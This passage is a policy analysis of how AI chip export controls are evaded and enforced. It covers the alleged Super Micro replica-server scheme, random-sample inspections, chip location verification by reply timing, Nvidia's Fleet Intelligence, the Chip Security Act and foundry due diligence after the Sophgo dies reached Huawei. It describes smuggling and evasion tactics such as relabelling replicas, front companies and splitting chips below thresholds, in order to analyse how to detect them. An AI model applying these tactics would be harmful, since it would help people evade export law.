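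The company planned a stricter audit for August 2025. By then, prosecutors say, the real servers had left for China, and the group had staged non-working replicas at Company-1's warehouses. Sun estimated that the staging would take about 100 people, plus forklift operators. During the audit, a Super Micro auditor was allegedly being entertained elsewhere at Company-1's expense, and Sun supplied photos and videos of the replicas, according to a news report carried by KEYT. Sun then texted Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw replied, "That's spectacular!" and placed new orders within days.

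On 19 December 2025, a Commerce Department officer came to inspect Company-1's purchases. A surveillance recording from the day before allegedly shows Sun and another broker preparing some of the same replicas. They used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and attach others, then packed the replicas in Super Micro boxes. During the inspection, Sun allegedly introduced himself as "Michael" from Company-1's law firm and answered the officer's questions.

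The August count is stronger evidence against inspections than the December staging. If the allegations are true, the count deceived Super Micro's compliance team, though one of the people responsible for it was not there. The Justice Department describes the December staging only as an attempt to pass the inspection, so it is weaker evidence that a BIS officer would mistake a replica for a server.

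Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The first three charges were in the March indictment. According to EconoTimes, the written plea agreement is dated 12 November and requires Sun to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. The plea establishes that Sun joined these conspiracies, but it does not confirm every sum and text message in the indictment or decide the case against the other two men.

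Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and presents itself as a victim of the deception. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, said the alleged conduct broke company policy, and its independent directors opened an investigation. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. In 2006, Super Micro pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran through a distributor in Dubai.

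### What would have exposed the replicas

The alleged deception required time, movable labels, a cooperative or absent auditor, and a count done without switching anything on. Changing any one of these conditions would have made the deception harder.

Surprise visits would have left too little time to bring in 100 workers and thousands of replicas, although a group that keeps its replicas in place, as this one allegedly did between August and December, needs less warning before the next visit. Such visits are legally and diplomatically difficult, since a host government that insists on arranging each one can also warn the company. The November 2026 rule now requires an export licence for many chip sales in Southeast Asia, and BIS could make access at short notice a condition of those licences. The host state would still have to agree, and some governments will not want foreign officials arriving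 unannounced.

Switching a server on shows that it works, which no replica could have done. It takes longer than reading a sticker, and a warehouse may not have a suitable power supply. An inspector can save time by testing a random sample. If a fraction *f* of the servers are fakes and the inspector tests *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one fake is roughly:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If a tenth of the servers are fakes, testing a sample of 30 gives a 96% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% are fakes, the inspector needs to test nearly 300 for a 95% chance. If all 2,107 units in the August audit were replicas, trying to start any one of them would have exposed a fake. The inspector must choose the sample, preferably from the exporter's list of serial numbers, because a dishonest owner would offer the machines that work.

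A working server may not be the one that was exported, because its owner could have put a controlled server's sticker on a cheaper machine or on a similar one bought elsewhere. Attestation, in which a chip provides signed proof of its identity, would let an inspector check that the counted chips are the ones the exporter sold, if the manufacturer had recorded which buyer received each chip. The inspector would also need to connect to the owner's machines, and a cloud company might resist this if the machines held confidential data.

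Avellar (2026) concludes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that on-site inspections are effective but too expensive to be routine, so BIS should keep them for high-risk exports. A video walkthrough is cheaper. An auditor watches remotely and directs someone at the site, who might have to open a particular box or start a particular server. This is much stronger evidence than the photos and videos that Sun allegedly supplied, because the auditor chooses what to see. But the owner still controls the building and the camera, and Avellar warns that a company could stage the scene or use AI to generate a false video feed.

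Independent auditors could add staff that BIS does not have. Avellar suggests that BIS could accredit outside firms to carry out checks, though no such system exists yet. An outside auditor would have had no job at Super Micro to protect, but might still want to please whoever was paying. Accreditation would help reduce this risk if BIS repeated some of the audits itself and expelled firms that reported false counts. Sending two auditors from different firms, rather than one auditor alone, would also make bribery or distraction harder, but would roughly double the labour cost.

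### What a genuine count leaves open

Even an accurate count of working, correctly identified servers covers only one day at one known site. If BIS visits once a year, a buyer who ships the servers out the day after a visit has about a year before the next count. More frequent visits would shorten that period, but BIS has so few officers that each extra visit means leaving another buyer unchecked. A count also doesn't reveal undisclosed sites, remote users or what the chips are computing.

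Avellar proposes running automatic location checks most of the time, with an inspection or video call when something looks wrong. Location checks can detect a move between visits, but a chip still in its box cannot respond to them, so BIS would still depend on visits for chips in warehouses. The Super Micro replicas stood in for servers that were supposedly in storage.

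## Can a chip prove where it is?

Location verification times a chip's reply to a message to work out the farthest away the chip could be. An inspector might see a server once a year, but this check can be done from another country whenever the chip is running. A fast reply can prove that a chip is near Singapore and therefore not in China. A slow reply proves much less, and no reply proves almost nothing by itself. Nvidia has a tool that works partly this way, and Congress is considering a bill that could make such checks compulsory for exported AI chips.

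### How a reply time limits distance

The main proposal for AI chips is IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, published in 2024. It relies on landmarks, which are servers at places the verifier knows, and on a secret key stored in each chip. The check has four steps:

1. A landmark sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
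2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature, which only that chip's key could have produced.
4. The verifier calculates the greatest distance at which the chip could be:

maximum distance = ½ × reply time × signal speed

The time is halved because the signal travels both ways. Using a new number each time stops the owner from recording one answer and replaying it from somewhere else.

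Nothing travels faster than light in a vacuum, which covers about 300,000 km a second. Hong Kong is about 2,590 km from Singapore, so light needs about 17 milliseconds for the round trip. If a landmark in Singapore receives a signed reply from the chip in less than that, the chip is not in Hong Kong. It could still be in a nearer part of China. Sanya, on the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, and ruling it out requires a reply in under about 13 milliseconds.

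Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, or 200,000 km a second, so the round trip to Hong Kong by cable takes at least 26 milliseconds. A verifier could calculate distances from the fibre speed and accept slower replies, but a faster radio or laser link might then make a chip seem closer than it is. Using the speed of light in a vacuum rules this out for any technology, but it makes every calculated distance 50% longer, so more chips that are where their owners say they are fail the check. After trying real network measurements, IAPS thought this might happen more than half the time.

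In one of its examples, the assumed signal speed determines whether China can be ruled out. A message from a Tokyo data centre takes 4.665 milliseconds to reach a landmark in Osaka. At fibre speed, the chip is at most 933 km from Osaka, which excludes China. At vacuum speed, the limit grows to 1,400 km, just far enough to include Shanghai. A message from Shanghai to the same landmark takes 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 4,848 km at fibre speed and leaves most of China possible. With a second landmark in Tokyo, an honest company with chips there could show that they are outside China at either speed.

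### Why a relay cannot help, and why delay still matters

Suppose a smuggled chip is in Hong Kong, and its owner sets up an ordinary computer in Singapore to receive the landmark's messages. That computer does not have the chip's key, so it has to forward the random number to Hong Kong to be signed and wait for the signature. The reply still takes at least 17 milliseconds, plus the relay's own delay. A virtual private network, which disguises a computer's internet address, adds delay for the same reason. A better line can remove detours and congestion but cannot shorten the distance, so a verifier should base its time limit on the shortest physically possible travel time, not on typical internet speeds.

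An owner can always slow a reply, so a long reply time does not show that a machine is far from the landmark, though a short one shows that it is near. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) therefore calls reply time "one-sided evidence". Some methods estimate the chip's position from delays, and uneven delays could shift that estimate to the wrong country. An upper limit on distance is safer because extra delay can only increase it.

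Networks also add a lot of delay even when nobody is cheating. IAPS traced a message that travelled 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, which are 7,500 km apart. It also found that messages between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds round trip, slightly longer than messages between Seoul and Bratislava, which are about nine times as far apart. Light in fibre could travel 35,600 km in half that time, so a reply that slow could have come from anywhere on Earth.

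The verifier can reduce the problem by repeating the measurement, perhaps 20 times, and keeping only the fastest reply, since congestion can only delay a message. Using nearby landmarks helps even more. Alpay and Alpay first timed messages between a rented GPU server in Sofia, Bulgaria, and 30 measurement points. The tightest distance limit was 3,168 km. This ruled out nine of 11 false locations, but Reykjavik remained as plausible as Sofia.

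The test of a server with a newer Nvidia B200 used 169 measurement points around the world. The nearest got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, so the server could be at most 79 km from it. Together the measurements placed the server within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations. One point had to be discarded because its reply time was physically impossible for its registered position, so a verifier also needs to know where its own measurement points are. Both tests timed replies from the server, not signed replies from the GPU, so they are evidence about network timing but not about the whole check.

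The check must be more precise near some borders than others. Kuala Lumpur is about 300 km from Singapore, and Gdańsk in Poland is only about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad. A few landmarks would be enough for a whole continent far from any restricted country, but East Asia would need one in most large cities. IAPS originally thought several dozen worldwide would be enough. In 2025, Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year. That comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, at most about 5% of the current BIS budget.

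### Why GPS is weaker evidence

GPS can give a position to within a few metres, far more precisely than reply times can. But a GPS receiver calculates and reports its own position, and the verifier can't independently check it. Civilian GPS signals carry no proof of where they came from, so someone near the receiver can broadcast false ones. According to IAPS, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin did this in 2013 to steer an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments registering anything wrong.

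Data-centre walls and metal racks also block satellite signals, so the owner would have to install an antenna. Europe's Galileo system now offers authenticated signals, which may be harder to fake, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes. They could be a useful second check at sites close to a restricted border, where even a short reply time can't show which country the chip is in.

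### The secret key and the owner's access to the chip

A landmark can verify only that a reply came from something holding the chip's key. If someone copied the key into another device, that device could answer the landmark from Singapore while the real chip ran in China. *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers, quotes the compute security specialist James Petrie as saying that Nvidia stores the key on the chip itself, where it is small and difficult to remove.

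Making removal difficult may not be enough. Nvidia's signing function is part of its confidential-computing system, which protects cloud customers' data from other people using or running the same machines. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) says Nvidia did not design it to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access. The software developer Flashbots warns that attackers with physical access to a server can break the protections that attestation relies on. A smuggler always has physical access, so the check must withstand a more capable attacker than Nvidia planned for. Even so, a smuggler would have to defeat the protection on every chip, and a small reseller may lack the tools and skills of a government laboratory.

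Tee and Happel tested a way to identify chips without a key. Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between chips of the same model, which a program can measure as a fingerprint. On 24 Nvidia H200s, one run of the program identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and using the better of two runs identified it every time. But each run took about 2.9 seconds, and a 1% variation in that time is 29 milliseconds, long enough for a signal in fibre to travel 2,900 km and back. The run time would need to be very steady before the fingerprint could support a distance limit. It is also unclear whether fingerprints stay the same as chips age or get warmer.

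Another option is to add a separate security processor and seal it together with the AI chip in a casing that detects tampering. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that this would take one or two years to develop, then another year to produce in quantity and fit to existing chips.

### Chips that cannot answer

A chip can reply only when it has power and a network connection, and its owner must let the landmark's messages through the firewall. As Avellar points out, the method therefore reveals little between export and installation, when many smugglers move chips. A reply time also cannot identify a remote tenant, who may be using a chip in Singapore from anywhere.

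Most of the chips smuggled so far will also remain outside any new system. Nvidia introduced confidential computing with the H100 generation, so the A100s that allegedly reached China in the Tampa case probably cannot sign a suitable reply. H100s could do so after a firmware update, but a company holding smuggled chips has no reason to install it.

### What silence proves

Only a fast reply gives the verifier firm information about location.

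| Result | What the verifier learns | What could mislead the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Fast signed reply | The chip's key is within the calculated distance | A copied key |
| Slow signed reply | The key is in use somewhere | Congestion, an indirect route or deliberate delay |
| No reply | Nothing about location | Storage, repair, a power cut, a firewall, deliberate blocking or removal |

A single silent chip is therefore not proof of smuggling, because some chips at every large site fail and go offline for good. In one study that Avellar cites, a US supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs a year. At that rate, a site with 2,000 chips would lose about nine a year. If 500 of its chips went silent in the same week and stayed silent, failures could not explain it, though a power cut or a sale might. That pattern would give an investigator reason to inspect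 the site, as would a very slow reply from a site that used to answer quickly.

To draw more from a chip's failure to reply, regulators would have to put the burden of proof on its owner. A licence could require each chip to give a fast reply within a set time after delivery and then at regular intervals. The owner would have to account for any chip that missed a deadline. An undated, anonymous outline, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests that owners should report when they resell a chip or take it out of service, and that regulators should compare readings over hours or days before treating one as suspicious.

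The first deadline would be the hardest to set. If buyers had six months to install their chips, no one would count smuggled chips as missing until then. A two-week deadline would catch smugglers sooner but would also flag many buyers still waiting for a building or a power connection. BIS makes too few end-use checks to visit every site where a few chips haven't checked in.

For chips in storage, Avellar suggests that BIS choose serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office, where staff would verify and return them. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from China in time. Each site would need secure storage and people who can recognise a swapped serial number, so Avellar proposes starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. As with switching on a random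 sample of servers, a few requests would probably expose a buyer who had moved most of a shipment.

### From a demonstration to Nvidia's requirement

Engineers have demonstrated the basic method on H100s. Transformer reports that the demonstration used servers rented from Google's cloud as landmarks, so a verifier may not need to build its own network. Avellar calls the prototype rudimentary and estimates that developing the firmware for wider use would cost under $1 million.

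Nvidia introduced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as optional software for data-centre owners. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), it estimates location from communication delays and from telemetry, the data servers send about their own condition. The tool is free (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026).

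On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it "will require" Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States. Nvidia describes the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, but its statement gives no start date for the requirement. A Bloomberg report cited in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls the wider compliance programme a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

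Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about 0.5% of the world's frontier AI chips by Epoch AI's count. The new requirement will raise that share, but it applies only to foreign neoclouds. Janford Realtor and Hao Global were American firms, and Flying Tiger sold servers, so it is not clear that any of them would have counted. A smuggler could also avoid the requirement by buying through a reseller or a company that claims to want the chips for its own use.

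BIS would also depend on Nvidia for much of the evidence. Avellar reports that Nvidia runs the servers that measure the delays, and Nvidia loses sales if it finds that a large customer has diverted chips. BIS could reduce this conflict of interest by running some servers of its own and comparing its results with Nvidia's.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make voluntary checks mandatory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and four members of the House introduced a companion bill a few days later. The original version specifically required location verification on controlled chips and set a 180-day deadline.

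The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a looser version in March 2026. Rehman (2026) quotes its main provisions in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, as far as practicable with the techniques then available. It could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure.

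The options include inspections of the buyer's site, statements from the company and location signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Commerce Department would choose among them, and any one could satisfy the law. Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be unannounced. If the department chose only periodic audits, exporters could meet the new duty with the kind of stock count that the Super Micro group allegedly passed by deception. Location signals would add a check that does not depend on a visit.

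The bill's sponsors hope to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed including it and two other chip bills in the package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported a day later that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. The other two bills would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict exports of chipmaking equipment.

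Negotiators had not yet published the combined text, which Bloomberg expected within days. Faisal describes the Chip Security Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", so the combined text still seems to allow either a technical check or a stock count. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, wants a tag on every chip that leaves the United States, but the law may require something weaker.

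### Is it feasible, and is it a backdoor?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded to the technical proposal with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's summary of the interview. They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

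Foster has an interest in presenting his own bill as practical, but there is other evidence that the basic function works. According to AI Frontiers, Nvidia acknowledged in 2025 that it could develop a system to transmit limited location data. It has since built and deployed one. The association has a stronger case when it calls the technology untested. Fleet Intelligence began with customers who volunteered, and the H100 demonstration was a prototype. Neither is good evidence of how a check would perform against a company trying to hide thousands of chips it has smuggled. Other chipmakers may also be further behind than Nvidia.

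A second dispute is about trust. Critics compare location checks with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government proposal that would have given officials access to encrypted communications. Transformer reports that Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips after the bill appeared. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches (functions for disabling a chip remotely) and argued that adding them would be a bad idea. The company worries that foreign customers will stop trusting American chips and buy from competitors such as Huawei.

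Supporters answer that a location check needs neither function. The check gives the landmark the chip's identity and rough distance, but no information about the customer's data or what the chip is computing. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety, says the law would explicitly forbid kill switches. But the passage it quotes, from a version of the bill before the March 2026 changes, says only that nobody may read the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Under that wording, the government could not use this law to demand a kill switch, but a manufacturer could still add one, and Congress could require one later.

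The Clipper Chip is therefore a weak comparison for the location check itself, but foreign buyers have some reason to worry about what might follow. IAPS lists remote lockdown and reduced performance among the actions regulators might eventually take against chips in forbidden places. The location function would also arrive as a firmware update that customers cannot easily inspect. Nvidia could publish the function's code so that customers could see what it sends, but they would still have to trust the rest of the firmware, as they already do.

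## Can a foundry tell who its chips are really for?

Location checks work only on chips whose designer built in a secret key and the firmware to use it. A company can avoid them by designing its own AI accelerator and ordering it from a foundry through a front company. US rules have kept Huawei from ordering advanced chips from TSMC since 2020, but Huawei appears to have obtained two or three million TSMC dies (the bare pieces of silicon inside a chip) through another Chinese firm, Sophgo. TSMC apparently didn't know who would use the dies, though it knew what it was making and who was paying.

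### From a layout to a finished chip

Most companies that design AI chips, including Nvidia, don't own a factory. They send a layout, a file giving the position of every transistor and wire, to a foundry, which makes chips that other firms design. The foundry prints the layout many times across a silicon wafer, and each copy is a die. A packaging firm then mounts one or more dies on a base that connects them to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The foundry TSMC can do the packaging itself, but a designer may also take the dies to an independent packager, known as an OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test) firm.

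A front company is harder to spot among a foundry's customers than among server buyers. Someone who buys 130 servers needs a building with enough electricity to run them, and an inspector can visit it. A chip designer needs little more than an office, and many genuine designers are small firms that keep their products secret.

A foundry also may not know how powerful the finished product will be. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a customer's contract may forbid the foundry to analyse the design file, and it is hard to judge a chip's performance from that file anyway. If the customer has the dies packaged elsewhere, the foundry never sees the finished product. A die that looks too weak to need a licence could end up in a package that needs one.

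### How a Huawei chip led back to Sophgo

TSMC says it stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, after US sanctions, according to DIGITIMES Asia's *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns*. Four years later TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to study them, opened a Huawei Ascend 910B and found that one of its dies came from TSMC. The 910B was then seen as the most advanced AI chip available from a Chinese company. The Japan Times (2024) reported that TechInsights told TSMC before publishing its findings, and that TSMC notified the US Commerce Department in early October 2024.

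A TSMC die found in a Huawei product matched one TSMC had been making for Sophgo, two people familiar with the US investigation told Reuters. The match is stronger evidence of evasion than the die's presence, which is not proof by itself because Huawei could have stockpiled dies before the 2020 cut-off. Sophgo was a believable customer because it designs its own AI processors and is an ally of Bitmain, which sells cryptocurrency-mining machines.

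TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo. In November 2024, the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China AI-capable chips made with 7-nanometre or more advanced processes, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). Two months later, BIS added Sophgo to its Entity List, which names companies that need a licence to receive US-controlled goods.

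Both Chinese companies denied the connection in October 2024, but neither explained in its statement why the dies matched. Sophgo said it had never had any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei and had given TSMC a report of its own investigation. Huawei said it had produced no chips through TSMC since the 2020 rules took effect.

Two estimates of how many dies TSMC made have been published, but outsiders cannot check either one. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC made about three million dies matching Sophgo's design, according to Mezha.Media, though news reports do not explain how he reached that estimate. Gregory Allen, the policy analyst who testified about smuggling, said in March 2025 that the number was more than two million, a figure he attributed to government officials.

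Each of these dies is roughly a third as fast as an H100, so two to three million would come to between 650,000 and one million H100-equivalents. The low end is close to Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China. Huawei would have got less than these totals, since some dies fail during packaging and each working one needs HBM.

The Commerce Department was still investigating TSMC in April 2025, when Reuters' sources said a settlement might cost the company $1 billion or more. US rules allow a penalty of up to twice the value of the unlawful transactions. If $1 billion is the maximum penalty, the orders were worth about $500 million, or $170 to $250 per die. Smugglers allegedly sold the B300 servers in the Keelung case for about $36,000 per chip. Huawei still had to pay for memory, packaging and its own design work, but ordering dies through another firm would have been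 far cheaper than buying smuggled accelerators.

Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* said at the time that the department had taken no official action. The department would normally begin with a proposed charging letter, which lists the violations and gives the company 30 days to respond. No billion-dollar penalty had followed by February 2026. That month, the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for shipments to SMIC, China's largest foundry. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) ranked this as the second-highest penalty in BIS history. The hard-drive maker Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 for sales to Huawei.

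### The foundry due diligence rule

Until January 2025, a foundry could largely rely on what its customer said about a chip's performance. BIS had published a warning sign, a product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but it later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limit and that foundries had no guidance for those.

The foundry due diligence rule reversed the burden of proof by presuming that certain chips are controlled data-centre accelerators, which a foundry or packager needs a licence to export. It applies to logic chips, which do calculations, made with a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process. (Smaller numbers mean newer processes that fit more transistors into the same area.) BIS based the rule on the process because a foundry always knows which one it used.

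There are three ways to overcome the presumption. The first depends on who designed the chip. BIS accepts statements about performance from approved designers, a list that began with 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Tesla. Designers based in Taiwan or certain allied countries could also qualify as "authorised" if they had no parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country. The foundry must fill in a questionnaire about each authorised designer and report that designer's orders to BIS every quarter. Warning signs include a customer that seems to be overpaying or that names a freight company as the final destination. Since April 2026, a designer can be authorised only for the 180 days after it applies for full approval.

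Sophgo could not have used this route because its headquarters are in China. Until April 2026, a front company in Taiwan that hid its Chinese owner might have qualified. If the company was a working design business like Sophgo, the questionnaire might not have exposed it.

The second way is for the foundry to package the chip itself, outside China and the other embargoed countries, and attest that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. Nobody has to count the transistors. The rule estimates the number for each die and adds up the dies in the package:

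approximate transistor count = transistors per mm² for the process × die area in mm²

TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits about 91 million transistors into a square millimetre, so a single die reaches 30 billion transistors at about 330 mm² and 50 billion at about 550 mm². The main die in Huawei's original Ascend 910 of 2019 measured 456 mm², which gives about 41 billion. If the die that Sophgo ordered was at least that big, it would have failed the new 30-billion-transistor test but might have passed the old 50-billion one.

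The third way uses the same limits, but an independent packager makes the attestation. The packager must be one of 24 companies that BIS has vetted, such as Amkor and ASE. This would have stopped Sophgo if the die was as large as Huawei's earlier one, which would exceed the limits, or if Huawei had it packaged in China, where no approved packager would have handled it.

On these facts, the rule would have required TSMC to obtain a licence before it shipped Sophgo's dies, whatever Sophgo said about them. But foundries soon had reason to doubt that the rule still applied, because it relied on the licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS said in May 2025 it would not enforce. BIS guidance in May 2026 did not settle the matter, since it left out due diligence duties for chip producers, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee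 (2026) in July said the loophole "remains open today". In August, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, asked BIS to confirm that the rule was in force, Alper reported for Reuters.

### What changed in November 2026

The November 2026 BIS rule keeps the presumption but makes it harder for designers in certain countries to overcome. The South Korean journalist 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, reports that a designer can no longer use transistor counts to overcome it if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, Russia or another country on the US lists of concern. The same applies to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Unless a designer in one of these countries is approved or authorised, its chip needs a licence.

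The newer rule is meant to stop a Chinese company from evading the transistor limit by setting up a subsidiary in Southeast Asia, dividing an AI chip into parts that each fall below the limit, and ordering them from a Taiwanese or South Korean foundry. Under the earlier rule, an honest attestation about each part could have been enough.

The change would have made little difference in Sophgo's case, because a die of the likely size already failed the transistor test. But it removes the need to trust the measurement, since TSMC would only have had to know that Sophgo was Chinese, which was public knowledge.

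The new test works less well against a company that conceals its nationality. A front company that passes for Japanese or German can still use the transistor count. It may not need to, because the November rule also withdrew the worldwide licence requirement. A chip that counts as controlled can now go to many countries without a licence. US law still requires a licence if the true parent is Chinese, but the foundry has to discover that first. The Bureau of Industry and Security tells foundries to investigate direct and indirect ownership, which means reading company registers and shareholder agreements that a front company may have falsified.

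The rule has also affected many chips unrelated to AI. *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that TSMC will halt some orders for 16-nanometre and more advanced chips until the customers obtain US licences. Chinese designers will mostly have to use older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without HBM or advanced packaging. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) describes a threat to chips for smartphones, televisions and cars. Most of these chips are far too weak to train a large model, and under the earlier rule a packager's attestation could have cleared them. BIS will now have to process licence applications for them or leave their designers without a supplier.

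### What the factories can see

A foundry cannot track a die to its final user, but the foundry and its partners have evidence about the chip that customs officers and cloud providers lack.

| Evidence | Who has it | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process and die area | Foundry | The approximate transistor count of each die | How many dies will share a package |
| Memory connections in the layout | Foundry, if its contract allows it to look | Whether the die is built to use HBM | Who will use it |
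| Resemblance to a known chip | Foundry, if its contract allows it to look | A restricted company's design under another name | A design the foundry has never seen |
| Contents of the package | Packager | The total transistor count and the amount of HBM | What happens to the chip after delivery |
| Size of the order | Foundry and packager | More chips than the customer could plausibly sell | Orders divided among several firms |
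| HBM purchases | Memory maker and packager | Roughly how many accelerators the customer can build | Memory bought earlier and stored |

Comparing layouts might have exposed the Sophgo order earliest. TSMC had made the original Ascend 910 for Huawei before 2020, so it had a Huawei design to compare with new ones. DIGITIMES Asia reports that TSMC alerted the US authorities after receiving an order that resembled Huawei's processor, which suggests the comparison is possible. A foundry could use software to search each new layout for close matches to earlier ones, without its staff reading the customer's design. Contracts that forbid such analysis would need to change, and BIS could require that in its rules.

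The volume was another clue. A standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 120 dies of 456 mm², so three million dies would take at least 25,000 wafers. A foundry could ask a customer ordering that many who was buying the finished product, then contact some of those buyers. If Sophgo was the real user of millions of dies, its sales of AI processors under its own name should have been visible in the market.

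HBM provides a separate check because an accelerator die is of little use without it. Few companies make HBM, and BIS has controlled exports of some of it since December 2024. Each accelerator needs a fixed number of stacks, so a packager can compare the memory it receives with the chips it sends back. If a designer buys enough memory for 100,000 accelerators but has only 20,000 packaged at approved firms, the rest may be going to an undeclared packager. A mismatch is grounds for questions but doesn't prove a violation, because customers also buy spare stock and some networking chips use HBM.

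No single company holds all these records. BIS could combine them by requiring foundries, packagers and memory makers to report the same order under one reference number. It could then check that the number of dies leaving the foundry matches the number packaged, scrapped or in storage. Under an international agreement, inspectors might do this inside the plants. Chinese foundries would also have to take part, because a company that loses access to TSMC can turn to SMIC, whose order books neither TSMC nor BIS can see.

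If the factory checks fail, a teardown can still show where a die came from, but only after someone obtains a finished product. In the Sophgo case, TSMC had probably made most of the dies by the time TechInsights opened the package. TechInsights (2025) announced in August 2025 that it had completed its first analyses of the Ascend 910C, the 910B's successor.

### Why Nvidia's tracking does not cover these chips

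Huawei's accelerators cannot respond to Nvidia's location checks because they lack Nvidia's keys and firmware. Nor would the missing responses be flagged, because a verifier flags them only for chips on its list, and Nvidia's list contains only Nvidia's products. Huawei could therefore fill a data centre with dies from Sophgo's orders without the checks detecting it, even if every H100 reported its location correctly.

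The Chip Security Act would have the same difficulty if it became law, because a designer who hides a chip's performance will also say that the act does not cover the chip. BIS could forbid foundries to make any AI accelerator without an identity key, but the foundry would first have to recognise the design as an accelerator. For that it would rely on die area, memory connections and ownership, the same evidence it needs to enforce the present rule.

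## Can many weaker or consumer GPUs stand in for controlled chips?

A company can avoid smugglers and front companies by buying chips too weak to need a licence. Enough of these chips will match the raw speed of any number of H100s, and export rules mostly restrict the performance of each chip, not how many a buyer has. Gaming cards can already run moderately sized models. Training on them is much harder because the chips must exchange so much data. In the main public test so far, in mid-2026, about 100 mostly consumer and workstation GPUs did roughly the work of 25 H100s.

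### Where the export limits fall

The export entry for AI chips, as BIS published it in February 2025, uses two measures. One is TPP. The other is performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ die area in mm²

A data-centre chip falls under the strictest control if it has at least 4,800 TPP, or at least 1,600 TPP and a density of at least 5.92. A lower tier covers chips with at least 2,400 TPP and a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 TPP and a density of at least 3.2.

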